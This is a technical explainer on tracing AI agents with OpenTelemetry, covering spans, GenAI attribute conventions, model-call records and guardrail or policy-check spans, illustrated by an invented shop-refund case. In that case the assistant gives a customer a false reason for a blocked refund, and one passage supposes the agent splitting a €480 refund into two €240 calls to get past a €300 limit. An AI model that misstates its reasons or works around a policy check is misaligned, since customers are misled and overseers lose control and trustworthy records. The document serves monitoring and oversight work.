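# Tracing the policy and model decisions of AI systems, and what the traces can show

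## What a trace is, and the refund case used as an example

A trace is the linked record of the steps that a computer system takes to handle one request. Engineers at large websites have kept traces for well over a decade, mainly to find out which part of a system is slow or broken. Operators of AI systems, meaning the organisations that run them, now also keep traces because an assistant built on a language model may turn down a refund or change a booking, and somebody may later have to establish what it did and why. A trace can partly show this, but how much it shows depends on what the person asking means by "why", which can stand for quite different questions in these systems.

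### How an AI system handles a request

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't look up an order or pay out money by itself, so developers put a program around it. The industry calls this combination an agent. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. In each round, the model's output determines the next steps, the program carries them out, and the results go into the model's input for the following round. The loop runs until the task is complete, a resource limit is reached, or the surrounding platform stops it.

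Some of these steps use tools, which are functions outside the model, such as an order lookup. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program lists the available tools in the model's input, the model writes a structured call with the tool's name and the values to use, and separate software executes the call. Until that software runs it, the call is only text, so the program can first check it against a policy. Other steps are retrievals, in which the program searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. Many systems also run guardrails, which are policy checks on the content going into or out of a model or tool.

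Steinder and Franke stress that an agent can behave differently each time it gets the same input, whereas an engineer can usually reproduce a fault in a conventional program by running it again. The contrast is slightly overstated, since large conventional systems also fail in ways that nobody can reproduce. Still, because an agent's behaviour varies, an operator cannot find out what an assistant did last Tuesday by sending it the same message today, and needs a record made at the time.

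### The refund case

In the refund case, which is invented, a customer writes to an online shop's assistant to ask for a refund on a €480 order that arrived 12 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the request is valid. Each step the assistant takes appears in the trace as one span, which is a named, timed entry. The assistant takes the following steps.

| Span | Step | What happens (invented) |
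|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole request | Begins with the customer's message and ends with the reply |
| 2 | Input guardrail | Lets the message through |
| 3 | First model call | Proposes a call to `lookup_order` |
| 4 | `lookup_order` | Runs, and returns the price (€480) and the delivery date (12 days ago) |
| 5 | Retrieval | Returns three documents, one of them on the 30-day return window |
| 6 | Second model call | Proposes a call to `issue_refund` for €480 |
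| 7 | Policy check on `issue_refund` | Blocks the call, because a rule limits automatic refunds to €300 |
| 8 | Third model call | Writes the reply, which tells the customer that the 30-day window has passed |
| 9 | Output guardrail | Lets the reply through |

The `issue_refund` tool never runs, so the trace contains a proposal and a block but no span for a payment. The block is correct under the shop's rule, but the reason given in the reply is false, and a customer who believes it may drop a valid claim.

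### Spans and the traceparent header

Google made the idea of a trace as a tree of spans widely known. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described how the company's engineers followed a single web search across potentially thousands of machines. Most new tracing code now builds on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project formed in 2019 by merging OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Its host foundation, CNCF, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

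In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier, its trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that gave rise to it. The root span has no parent. In the refund case, span 1 is the root and the other eight are its children. Under OpenTelemetry's specification, a trace is the set of spans joined by parent links, with no separate master document listing them. One trace usually covers one turn of a conversation. Arize, a vendor of AI monitoring tools, groups the turns of a longer conversation into a session.

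Details of the step are recorded in the span as named values called attributes. The policy check might carry the tool's name, the amount and the rule that applied. For model calls, OpenTelemetry has a shared vocabulary called the GenAI conventions. When the exact time of something within a span matters, such as the arrival of the first word of a reply, developers have recorded it as an event with its own timestamp. Under the plan in OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API*, new code instead writes events as log entries that carry the current span's identifiers, while existing span events remain valid.

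Each span also has a status. The default, Unset, means that the operation finished without an error, and all nine spans in the refund case could have it. The policy check worked as intended, and the third model call returned a fluent sentence with no technical fault. A dashboard that counts errors would show nothing unusual.

The spans of one trace often come from different machines, so each program has to pass on enough information for the next one to attach its spans in the right place. This information is the trace context. For web requests W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains the web's technical specifications, puts it in a line called `traceparent`:

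`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | `00` | The version of the format |
| trace-id | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | 16 bytes that identify the whole trace |
| parent-id | `b7ad6b7169203331` | 8 bytes that identify the caller's current operation |
| trace-flags | `01` | Eight on/off bits, of which this version uses only the last, the "sampled" flag |

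Suppose the shop keeps its orders on a separate service. The assistant's program sends this header with the lookup, and the order service creates span 4 with the same trace-id and `b7ad6b7169203331` as its parent. If the order service then calls a database, it passes on the same trace-id but puts the identifier of its own operation in the parent-id field. An engineer can later collect every span with that trace-id and rebuild the tree from the parent links.

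When the header does not arrive, the receiving service starts a new trace with its own trace-id, and the lookup appears in the records as an unrelated event. The software company Red Hat encountered this problem when it built an IT help assistant on Llama Stack, a server that runs models and tools. It found that versions 0.2 and 0.3 did not automatically forward the trace context to the tool servers in the calls it used, so its developers had to add the header by hand.

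The header is designed to hold very little. W3C forbids tracing vendors to put personal or otherwise sensitive information in it, so the customer's name and the order number have to be sent another way. A sampled flag of 1 means that the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. Services further along may still not record theirs, since many operators keep only a fraction of their traces.

### Logs, metrics and audit records

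A log is a series of timestamped entries about single events. The order service's log might contain a line for the lookup, but someone would have to work out which customer message led to it. According to OpenTelemetry's documentation, a span looks much like a structured log entry. The difference is that spans have identifiers, which tie entries from many machines to one request and put them in a hierarchy. A metric is a measurement of a service while it runs, such as the number of blocked refunds per hour. It could alert the shop to a sudden rise in blocks but couldn't explain why a particular refund was blocked.

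Audit records are harder to separate from traces, because the same data can serve as both. An audit record has to satisfy somebody outside the engineering team about who did what and on what authority, so it should cover every case and be hard to alter afterwards. Tracing was developed under looser requirements. Sigelman and colleagues found that tracing one request out of thousands was enough for many of their purposes. That is reasonable for finding a slow server, but it doesn't help a customer whose disputed refund wasn't in the sample. They also left the contents of messages out of Dapper by default, for privacy. A trace that left them out in the refund case would show that the third model call took place and how long it took, but not the false sentence it produced.

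Google's engineers came to use Dapper in a way its designers had not planned, to check whether applications followed security policies, such as those on encryption, and whether programs with sensitive data contacted only components they were authorized to contact. The designers judged that these checks gave greater assurance than source code audits. This makes sense because a trace is evidence of what a program did on a given occasion, while source code shows what it can do.

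### Observability in control theory and in software

Vendors sell tracing tools under the name "observability", a term Rudolf Kalman introduced to control theory in 1960 with a much stricter meaning. In that field, the engineering association IEEE explains, a system is observable if different initial internal states always lead to distinguishable outputs, so an outside observer can in principle recover the state.

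A small example shows how demanding this is. Two leaking tanks start with unknown amounts of water, x₁ and x₂, and drain at known rates a and b. A single gauge measures the total:

y(t) = x₁e^(−at) + x₂e^(−bt)

If a and b differ, readings at two different times give two independent equations, which the observer can solve for x₁ and x₂. If a and b are equal, every reading depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, so the observer cannot work out how much water each tank held, however many readings they take. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable (able to be steered through the inputs). Gilbert (1963) similarly noted that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from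 the available outputs.

The software industry uses "observability" more loosely. In CNCF's announcement, the foundation's technology chief speaks of the visibility that people need to understand and oversee complex systems, which doesn't imply that the records determine the internal state. This looser sense is useful, but it invites overstatement. An Amazon director says in the same announcement that OpenTelemetry is how developers "see inside their agents' decisions". That is fair if "inside" means the steps of the program around the model, which are the lookup, the retrieval and the block. An ordinary trace holds, at most, the model's input and output text. Kalman's theorem concerns linear systems and a language model is not one, so the comparison is only an analogy, but the tanks with equal drain rates fairly illustrate the difficulty of inferring internal state from outputs.

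### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose now that the customer complains, and the shop's manager asks why the assistant refused the refund and gave the reason it did.

She may want to know which rule blocked the refund. The policy check is ordinary code that compared €480 with €300. If span 7 correctly records the rule and the amount, she can answer her question almost completely from the trace. The 30-day window had nothing to do with the block, regardless of what the customer read in the reply.

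Or she may be asking which inputs led the model to write that the window had passed. The retrieved document on the return window is an obvious candidate, but the third model call may also have had the delivery date, the notice of the block and the shop's standing instructions in its input. If the operator stored the text, the trace shows which of these were present, but not which of them affected what the model wrote. The parent links don't show this either. Sigelman and colleagues call them causal, but they record only which operation triggered which other operation, not whether a document influenced a sentence.

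Answering this question requires a comparison with a run in which something is different. Wang and colleagues give a formal version, taken from an earlier study, for finding the step at fault in a failed run. Let σ be the run, let f(σ) be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is at fault if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. They consider the definition limited, partly because a run can succeed and still contain false reasoning. Another difficulty is that the result depends on how success is defined. In the refund case, if success means that the customer gets her money, the definition may pick out the policy check, which did exactly what the shop wanted. If success means a truthful reply, it picks out the third model call. Someone therefore has to decide what the assistant should have done before applying the formula. Even then, the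 formula only identifies a step, and the manager asked about the inputs to that step.

Finally, she may be asking what computation inside the model produced the sentence. The model may have miscounted the days since delivery, or it may have ignored the date and produced a common reason for refusing refunds because its input included text about the return window. Both computations could produce the same sentence from the same input, and the trace would then be identical. Even if the model had written out a reason before its reply, that reason would not show which computation took place, because it is also output. To examine the computation directly, a researcher needs the model's internal numerical values, which a shop that calls a model over the internet does not normally receive.

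## Recording each model call

A shop that calls a model over the internet can record what its own program sends and what comes back. How much of this the trace includes depends on the instrumentation (the code that creates the spans) and its settings. By default, the span for a model call usually contains none of the text, only details such as the model's name, the time taken and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

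### The GenAI conventions and their status

These defaults come from the GenAI conventions. Before OpenTelemetry wrote them, each vendor of monitoring tools had its own names for the same facts, so an operator that changed vendors also had to change its instrumentation. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the project formed a working group in April 2024, at first to cover only calls from a client program to a model. Robbins and Molkova (2025) of Microsoft reported that the project's first instrumentation library was for OpenAI's Python client. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, calls the mid-2024 versions of the conventions sparse, with nothing on tools, agents or retrieval. Groves considers them usable from version 1.37 of mid-2025, which gave recorded messages a fixed structure.

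OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions Development, which means their definitions may change. In 2026 it moved them from its general set of conventions to a separate repository, created on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The old page now holds only a notice of the move (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move itself to June and reports that the new repository had no official release on 21 August. At that date, operators had no released version of the separate conventions to cite, so they had to record which revision of the text their instrumentation followed. Anyone who depends on exact names should check the repository for a later release.

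### What a model-call span contains

The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every attribute one of four requirement levels. Required attributes must be on every span of the relevant kind. Conditionally Required attributes must be present whenever a stated condition holds, such as the value being available. Instrumentation should add Recommended attributes by default, and Opt-In attributes only when the operator turns them on.

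In the conventions, "inference" means a model call. The table lists the main attributes of an inference span. The values shown are those that the third model call in the refund case (span 8) would have under default settings.

| Attribute | Level, April 2026 | Span 8 by default (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `chat` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required | `example_provider` |
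| `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally Required, if available | `example-large` |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Conditionally Required, when available | `conv_7731` |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | `example-large-2026-08-15` |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | Recommended | `resp_0419` |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Recommended | `["stop"]` |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Recommended | Absent, because the program did not set it |
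| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Recommended | 2,720 |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended | 80 |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-In | Absent |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-In | Absent |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-In | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-In | Absent |

Only the operation and the provider are Required, so an investigator could learn little more from a span that follows the conventions than that the program held a chat with some company's model. Most instrumentation also adds the Recommended values, which help in working out cost and speed. OpenTelemetry makes all text written by the customer, the shop or the model Opt-In because it is often sensitive and large. Choosing whether to store that text on the span, elsewhere or not at all is part of protecting prompts.

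Products follow the same default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that developers using VS Code's Copilot, a coding assistant, have to turn on a separate setting before prompts and tool arguments appear in its traces. Microsoft's sample code for its agent framework also has an explicit line that turns on "sensitive data". A team that installs a tracing library and keeps the default settings probably won't discover that the text is missing until it gets its first complaint.

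### Requested model, responding model and provider

Model providers often offer a short name, or alias, that points to the current version of a model. In OpenTelemetry's example, a program requests `gpt-4` and the version `gpt-4-0613` produces the reply. The conventions keep the two names in separate attributes because the alias shows what the program requested, and only the full name identifies the version that replied. If a provider points the alias `example-large` at a new version in September, an investigator who has only the alias can't tell which version produced a reply in August.

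The responding model's name is only Recommended, "if available", because the instrumentation can only copy what the provider returns. Even a full name doesn't show whether the provider has changed the software around the model. For OpenAI, a separate attribute records a "system fingerprint", which identifies the serving configuration. OpenTelemetry has since renamed that attribute from `gen_ai.openai.response.system_fingerprint` to `openai.response.system_fingerprint`, so a search of old and new traces has to include both names.

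The provider's name is less reliable than its Required level suggests. OpenTelemetry states that instrumentation should set it to the best of its knowledge and that the value may differ from the actual provider. Azure, Gemini and various hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format from OpenAI's client library. Instrumentation built into that library may well record `openai` whoever runs the model, because the client and the request format are both OpenAI's. The attribute also indicates which provider-specific attributes to expect on the span, so it partly describes the format of the record.

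Gateways, which sit between a company's programs and several providers, make such errors more likely. The gateway in Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* accepts three common request formats and passes calls on to many different models. A program that calls it may see only the gateway's address. But the gateway can record the routing in its own span, and it does so even for scripts that have no instrumentation. If the shop's span and the gateway's span name different providers, the gateway's is usually the better evidence. In a dispute, the shop may need to ask the provider for its records, and a wrong name would send the request to a company that never handled the call.

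### Agents, tools, retrievals and MCP

The span for an agent's whole run has the operation name `invoke_agent`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* again marks the operation and provider as Required, and marks the agent's name, its version and the conversation's identifier as Conditionally Required when available. An agent can run inside the operator's own program or on a vendor's service, which also has a `create_agent` span for setting up the agent. On a vendor's service, the agent's loop runs on the vendor's machines, so unless the vendor passes its spans on, the operator may get one long `invoke_agent` span where the refund case has nine spans.

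The conventions define an `execute_tool` span for running a tool. Only the operation name is Required. The tool's name is Recommended, and its arguments and result are Opt-In. By default, span 4 would show that `lookup_order` ran for 120 milliseconds but would omit the price and delivery date it returned.

The model's proposal to refund €480 is even harder to find. `issue_refund` never ran, so it has no `execute_tool` span. The proposed call is part of span 6's output, and recording that output is Opt-In. With content capture off, the finish reason `tool_calls` in span 6 shows that the model proposed a tool call, but not which one. The trace would then include the amount only if the policy check recorded it.

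The operation name is also the only attribute that OpenTelemetry always requires on a `retrieval` span. The search query and the documents found are Opt-In, and even when they are recorded, OpenTelemetry expects only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the shop records its returns page as `doc_14` with a score of 0.91 and rewrites the page a week later, the identifier will lead to the new wording, and the trace will have no copy of the old one. An operator can avoid this by adding the text to the trace or by keeping every version of a document under a separate identifier.

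Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists attributes for the method that the client called, the protocol version and the address of any resource it read. The tool's name goes under `gen_ai.tool.name`, as on other tool spans. The monitoring vendor OpenObserve notes that `mcp.tool.name`, which a developer might guess, does not exist in the conventions. The trace context travels inside the MCP message, in a field called `params._meta`, according to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation of a Go package. Unlike the `traceparent` header, this field also works for the MCP tools that run as local programs and exchange messages with the agent without a web request. Both the sender and the receiver need instrumentation that handles the field,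 or the tool's spans end up in a separate trace, as they did for Red Hat.

Wang of TrueFoundry lists further operations in the new repository, including planning, workflows and memory. A `plan` span marks a step that the agent's program treats as planning. It does not show the computation inside the model, and Wang warns against reading it as if it did.

### The span tree of the refund case

Here is the complete tree for the refund case, with invented names, times and token counts. Start times count from when the customer's message arrived, and the last column gives the finish reason for each model call.

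```
Span                                Start    Duration  Tokens in  out  Finish
1 invoke_agent refund-assistant      0 ms   3,990 ms
├─ 2 input guardrail                 5 ms      40 ms
├─ 3 chat example-large             50 ms     900 ms      1,150    35  tool_calls
├─ 4 execute_tool lookup_order     960 ms     120 ms
├─ 5 retrieval shop-policies     1,090 ms     180 ms
├─ 6 chat example-large          1,280 ms   1,100 ms      2,650    45  tool_calls
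├─ 7 policy check issue_refund   2,390 ms      10 ms
├─ 8 chat example-large          2,410 ms   1,500 ms      2,720    80  stop
└─ 9 output guardrail            3,920 ms      60 ms
```

An engineer looking for delays would want to know that the three model calls take 3.5 of the 3.99 seconds. The shop chose its own names for spans 2, 7 and 9, and what such spans should contain falls under recording policy decisions.

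Even when no text is stored, the token counts give some information about content. The program sends the whole history with every call, so the input grows. Between the first and second model calls, it grows by 1,500 tokens: 35 for the model's first output, 65 for the lookup result and 1,400 for the three documents. Between the second and third, it grows by 70: 45 for the model's proposal and the remaining 25 for the notice that the policy check had blocked the refund.

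An investigator can therefore infer that the model probably received a short notice, but not what the notice said. It could have been "Refund refused: amount exceeds the €300 limit for automatic refunds" or "Action not permitted, inform the customer politely". In the first case, the model gave a different reason even though the true one was in its input, while in the second the true reason was missing from the notice. These faults need different fixes, so the shop needs the text of the message to tell which one occurred.

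### What an investigator needs to reconstruct a call

To reconstruct a call means to establish exactly what the model received and under which settings. It takes more than most traces hold.

| Item | Where it goes under the April 2026 text | Present by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if the provider returns it |
| Rendered prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
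| Template version | No attribute on the inference span | No |
| Tool definitions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |
| Sampling settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.top_p`, `gen_ai.request.seed` and others | Only those that the program set |
| Retrieved text | `gen_ai.input.messages`; identifiers and scores in `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |

The rendered prompt is the full text sent to the model, after the program has inserted the customer's message, the documents and the tool results into its template. It is the most valuable item to record because a complete copy normally includes the retrieved text too. If instrumentation records messages, OpenTelemetry requires it to keep them in the order the program sent them. The standing instructions can be in a different attribute from the conversation, so a shop that records only the messages may lose the instructions on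 how the model should explain refusals.

If a prompt template contains faulty instructions, a record of its version lets the operator find every call that used them and the developer who made the change. A complete copy of the prompt shows only what one customer's call contained. The inference span has no attribute for the template version, so developers have to add their own or raise `gen_ai.agent.version` on the `invoke_agent` span each time they edit a template, which works only if they never forget.

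OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions (the descriptions of the available tools) by default because of their size, but they can influence a reply. If the description of `issue_refund` contained the words "for orders within the 30-day window", the model could have taken the false reason from there instead of from the retrieved document.

The sampling settings control how the serving software picks each token from the candidates the model rates as likely. Temperature, the best known, sets how often the software picks less likely tokens. When a program leaves a setting out of its request, as the shop's program does, the provider applies a default, and the instrumentation generally has nothing to record. It may be hard to establish two years later what the default was, even though it was easy to look up at the time. Several providers also let a client choose how much a model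 reasons before it answers, but the April text has no attribute for this choice on the inference span.

A complete checklist doesn't guarantee that anyone can run the call again. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe a set of agents they built at IBM on Granite 3 models. By the time they evaluated the system, nobody served those models any longer, so they ran every agent on newer ones. A team in that position could still read what its old model received and wrote, but could no longer test how that model would have answered a different prompt.

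### What the model provider may not expose

The operator's instrumentation runs on the operator's side of the connection, so the trace includes what happens between the provider receiving a request and returning a response only if the provider reports it. What is reported differs from one provider to another and changes over time, so an operator should read its provider's documentation on the following points and keep a dated copy with its traces.

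Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this is the part of the record that investigators tend to ask for. A provider may return all of the reasoning, a summary that another process made from it, or only a count of the tokens used. A trace without reasoning text therefore doesn't show that the model wrote none. Where there is text, whether full or summarized, it may not explain the answer.

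Routing is the provider's choice of which model handles a request, and which copy of that model on which machines. The responding model's name shows part of this choice if the provider reports it precisely, but it wouldn't show, for example, whether spans 6 and 8 ran on differently configured servers.

A provider may also add its own instructions to the operator's before the model reads them. The recorded input messages would still look complete, because they contain what the operator's program sent. Comparing token counts is a weak check for such additions. If the shop counts 2,500 tokens in its own text with the provider's counting tool and the provider reports 2,720, the extra 220 could be added instructions, but they could also be formatting or tool definitions. A provider could also leave its own additions out of the count.

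The provider may run safety checks on the input, the output or both. A check that stops a reply may appear in the operator's trace as an error or an unusual finish reason, depending on what the provider sends back. A check leaves no sign if it lets everything through, or if it makes the provider send the request to a more cautious model under the same public name. In the refund case, the shop therefore can't rule out such an intervention from its nine spans alone, although a safety check is unlikely to produce a false statement about a return window.

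The most useful attribute for this problem is the response identifier (`resp_0419` on span 8). The shop can use it to request the provider's record of that response, if the provider kept one and is willing or obliged to share it. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these gaps because it can record the missing steps itself.

### OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and mismatched names

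Two older vocabularies remain in wide use. OpenInference, from Arize, starts its attribute names with `llm.`, while the GenAI conventions use `gen_ai.`. OpenLLMetry, from Traceloop, also used `llm.` until early 2026, when it began renaming its attributes. Groves found that by May OpenLLMetry had finished the renaming for OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock and Gemini, but had adopted the new names for messages without the structure that goes with them.

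Groves ranks OpenInference low because its adapter replaces a framework's correct `gen_ai.` attributes with its own. The ranking is one engineer's opinion, and Datadog competes with Arize. For an investigator, the choice of vocabulary matters less than knowing which one a trace uses, because OpenInference's records may be fully informative to someone who searches for the right names.

Searching for the wrong attribute name produces no error message. Groves notes that a dashboard that queries one name shows zero when the value is recorded under another. Under OpenTelemetry's transition rules, existing instrumentation should keep its old names, from version 1.36 or earlier, until the operator opts in to the new ones. In May 2026, even OpenTelemetry's Python libraries, which Groves considers the cleanest available, used a format derived from version 1.28 by default. One company's traces can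 therefore have the provider under `gen_ai.system` in one service and `gen_ai.provider.name` in another. Groves's own slides label `gen_ai.usage.total_tokens` as a version 1.37 attribute, but the inference span in the April text has only separate counts for input and output tokens.

Storing values as the wrong type causes a similar loss. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, used the right names but sent every value as text, so a monitoring system had to convert "42" into a number before it could add up tokens. Traces can also contain extra records. When a framework creates its own spans and a developer also installs a separate tracing library, each model call may appear twice, and someone reading the refund case could conclude that the assistant had called the model six times.

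Groves advises developers to read their raw spans and to check them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official definitions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how the project uses a team of AI agents to write instrumentation for a new framework and test the output with Weaver before engineers review the code. This check catches a misspelt or outdated attribute name, but not a correct name with a false value, such as `openai` for a model that another company ran.

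### How a faulty recording looks

Some faults leave a record that looks complete. When a request uses a model alias, the sign of such a fault is that the responding model is missing or identical to the requested one. All the shop's spans from August and September then show `example-large`, and they show no cause for a change in the assistant's behaviour between the two months.

Truncation is harder to notice. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to shorten long messages and suggests preserving their data structure, so a record shortened this way opens normally in any viewer. Suppose the shop's tracing library cuts each message after 1,000 characters, about 250 tokens of English. The page on returns breaks off before a paragraph on high-value orders, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the model never received that paragraph. She could discover the mistake by checking the token count,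 because the stored text comes to far fewer than the 2,720 tokens that the provider reported for span 8.

Traces that store neither the prompt nor the template version don't show that the instructions were edited. If a developer adds "always give the customer a reason" on a Tuesday and false reasons start to appear on Wednesday, the spans from before and after the edit have the same names, the same model and nearly the same token counts, so people blame the model for a problem the edit caused. Other components may need recorded versions too. Siddharth and colleagues found defects in their agents that appeared only when they tested the prompts, the serving software and the parsers (the code that interprets a model's output) together.

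Streamed replies, which the provider sends piece by piece as the model writes them, are harder to record. In the April text, the section on streamed pieces contains only the word "TODO". The finish reason and token counts normally arrive at the end, so the instrumentation has to keep the span open until the last piece. If it closes the span when the reply begins, span 8 might last 300 milliseconds instead of 1,500 and have no finish reason or output count. If the customer closes the chat halfway through, the program may stop reading, and a library that handles this badly may store the partial reply as if it were complete, or never close the span. Tracing software usually exports a span only after it has ended, so if the span never closes, the third model call would be missing from the trace, and the trace would not show where the false sentence came from.

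## Recording each policy decision

The shop had to choose its own names for the guardrail spans and the policy check in the refund case because OpenTelemetry's releases offered no agreed span for them. Greptime's list of what versions 1.37 to 1.41 added to the GenAI conventions includes retrieval, MCP and workflows, but nothing for a policy check. Several organisations have created their own formats, which differ even on whether a denial counts as an error. An operator needs to know what kind of check it is recording before it picks one of these formats.

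### Five sources of policy decisions

A rule engine applies conditions that somebody wrote, such as the shop's €300 limit. A classifier is a model trained to score text, for instance for how offensive it is. A model used as a judge is a general language model that reads the text and written instructions, then returns a verdict. Other decisions come from a person who approves or rejects an action, or from a model provider that declines to answer.

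An investigator always needs to know what the check examined and what the decision was. She also needs the basis for the decision, the policy version and some sign of whether the check worked, and these three depend on the source.

| Source | Ground for the decision | Version to record | Sign that the check did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | The decisive rule and the values it compared | The rules | Engine error, missing input or timeout |
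| Classifier | The score and the threshold | The classifier and the threshold setting | No score, or content it cannot process |
| Model used as a judge | The verdict and any stated reason | The exact model and its instructions | A reply that contains no usable verdict |
| Human approval | The person's decision and stated reason | The guidance in force that day | An expired request, or automatic approval after a timeout |
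| Provider refusal | The code or text that the provider returned | Usually unknown, so the date and response identifier | An error that could equally be an outage |

It is easy to forget to record what a check examined because it seems obvious at the time. Suppose the output guardrail (span 9) in the invented shop case is a classifier for offensive language. It allowed the false sentence about the 30-day window because the sentence was polite. If the span records only "allow", the manager may think the guardrail checked whether the reply was true.

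An operator turns a classifier's score into a decision by setting a threshold. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* advises operators to start by blocking only high-confidence violations and to tighten the threshold as they gather data from real use. An operator that follows this advice will change its threshold several times within a year, so it should store the current threshold with every score. With the scores stored, it can also calculate how many past replies a stricter threshold would have blocked, which it couldn't do from the verdicts alone.

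A judge's verdict comes from a model call, so the operator needs the same details as for any other call. The reason the judge gives may not be what produced the verdict.

When a person approves an action, the operator should keep a copy of what that person saw. If the shop sent refunds above €300 to an employee instead of blocking them, an employee who saw the amount and the delivery date would have approved something different from one who saw only "Allow this tool call?". The record should also include who the employee was, when the request appeared and when they answered. An approval two seconds after a long request appeared suggests that the employee didn't read it. Approvals can take hours, and the assistant may have closed the conversation by then, so the approval system has to store the trace-id with its own entry.

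Provider refusals leave the operator with the least information. Unless the provider marks a refusal with a finish reason such as `content_filter`, the span shows the ordinary `stop`, and the operator can find the refusal only by reading the reply or running a classifier on it. The provider normally does not disclose the rule, score or policy version behind the refusal.

### The Kubernetes proposal

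Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes separate attributes for a check's decision and for whether the check ran properly, because a check can work and deny a call, or fail while the call goes ahead. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across many machines, and the proposal covers gateways and similar programs that pass an agent's calls on to its tools. The attribute `event.action` records the resulting action, `allow` or `deny`. The attribute `event.outcome` records whether the check ran properly, as `success`, `failure` or `unknown`.

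In the refund case, the span would record the block with the action `deny` and the outcome `success`. If the rule engine had crashed and the gateway had let the refund through anyway, the span would record `allow` and `failure`. If it recorded `deny` and `failure`, the customer would have been refused the refund because of an outage, and trying again later might help.

The gateway should add one span beneath the check for the rule that settled the outcome. For the refund, this rule might be called `auto_refund_limit`. The proposal also lets gateways add spans for rules that they evaluated but that did not contribute, with `security_rule.match` set to true or false. These would be useful here if the shop also has a rule against late returns, because a span showing that this rule did not match would contradict the reply the customer received.

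Many systems block every call that no rule permits, so an investigator could spend a long time looking for a rule that does not exist. Under the proposal, the gateway records such a denial in a span for a rule named `default-deny`. It also sets `security_rule.implicit` to true, because a team may have given one of its own rules the same name. This attribute also helps investigators identify the likely fix, since an implicit denial may only mean that nobody considered the call, while an explicit rule shows that somebody decided to forbid it.

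In the proposal's worked example, an agent acting for a support employee proposes to run `delete_customer_data`. No rule allows that role to do so, and the gateway returns an error. The resulting records are easy to misread. The authorization span has the outcome `success`, while an audit span for the same event has the outcome `failure`, apparently because that field refers to the attempted deletion. The agent's own span for the tool call has the status OK, so anyone who had only the agent's spans could conclude that it had deleted the customer's data.

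Agents often respond to a block by trying again with different values, and Kubernetes proposes a common trace-id to link the attempts. After the block on €480, the model in the refund case could have proposed two refunds of €240. The policy check would have correctly allowed each one, and only the linked attempts would show that the refunds totaled €480 despite a €300 limit. Under the proposal, programs also pass along identifiers for the agent and the person who authorized it, so that the gateway can use them in its decision.

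### Guardrail spans from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA

Pull request 3233, a draft change to OpenTelemetry's conventions, describes a shared guardrail span called `apply_guardrail`. None of the releases on Greptime's list includes it, so operators should check the conventions' new repository before relying on any of the names. Google and Microsoft already provide spans of this type.

Google's Model Armor screens the text going into and out of models. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* describes a parent span named `apply_guardrail` with one child span for the request and one for the response. The child spans hold the decision, the reason for it, the policy's identifier and the filters that the text violated. The parent span's attributes include only details such as the cloud region and the project, so you can tell from the parent span alone that Model Armor ran, but not what it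 decided.

One possible decision is `modify`, which means Model Armor removed sensitive data from the customer's text and passed the rest to the model. Google Cloud identifies the policy by the full name of its template but lists no attribute for the template's version, so spans from before and after a change to the template look alike. It also lists no attribute for a score.

Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* requires only the decision and the type of content, but it has optional fields for the policy version, the guardrail version and a hash of the input. An investigator can use the hash, a short fingerprint of the text, to confirm that a text stored elsewhere is the one the guardrail examined. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* adds an entry for each problem found, with a category, a severity and optionally a score between 0 and 1. It has no field for the threshold, so a score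 of 0.72 on a blocked reply doesn't show how close that reply came to passing.

In Microsoft's sample code, the program opens the span with the decision ALLOW, runs the check, and changes the decision to DENY if the check finds a problem. If the check stops before finishing, the span could end still marked ALLOW. A developer would do better to open the span with the decision the program will act on if the check doesn't finish.

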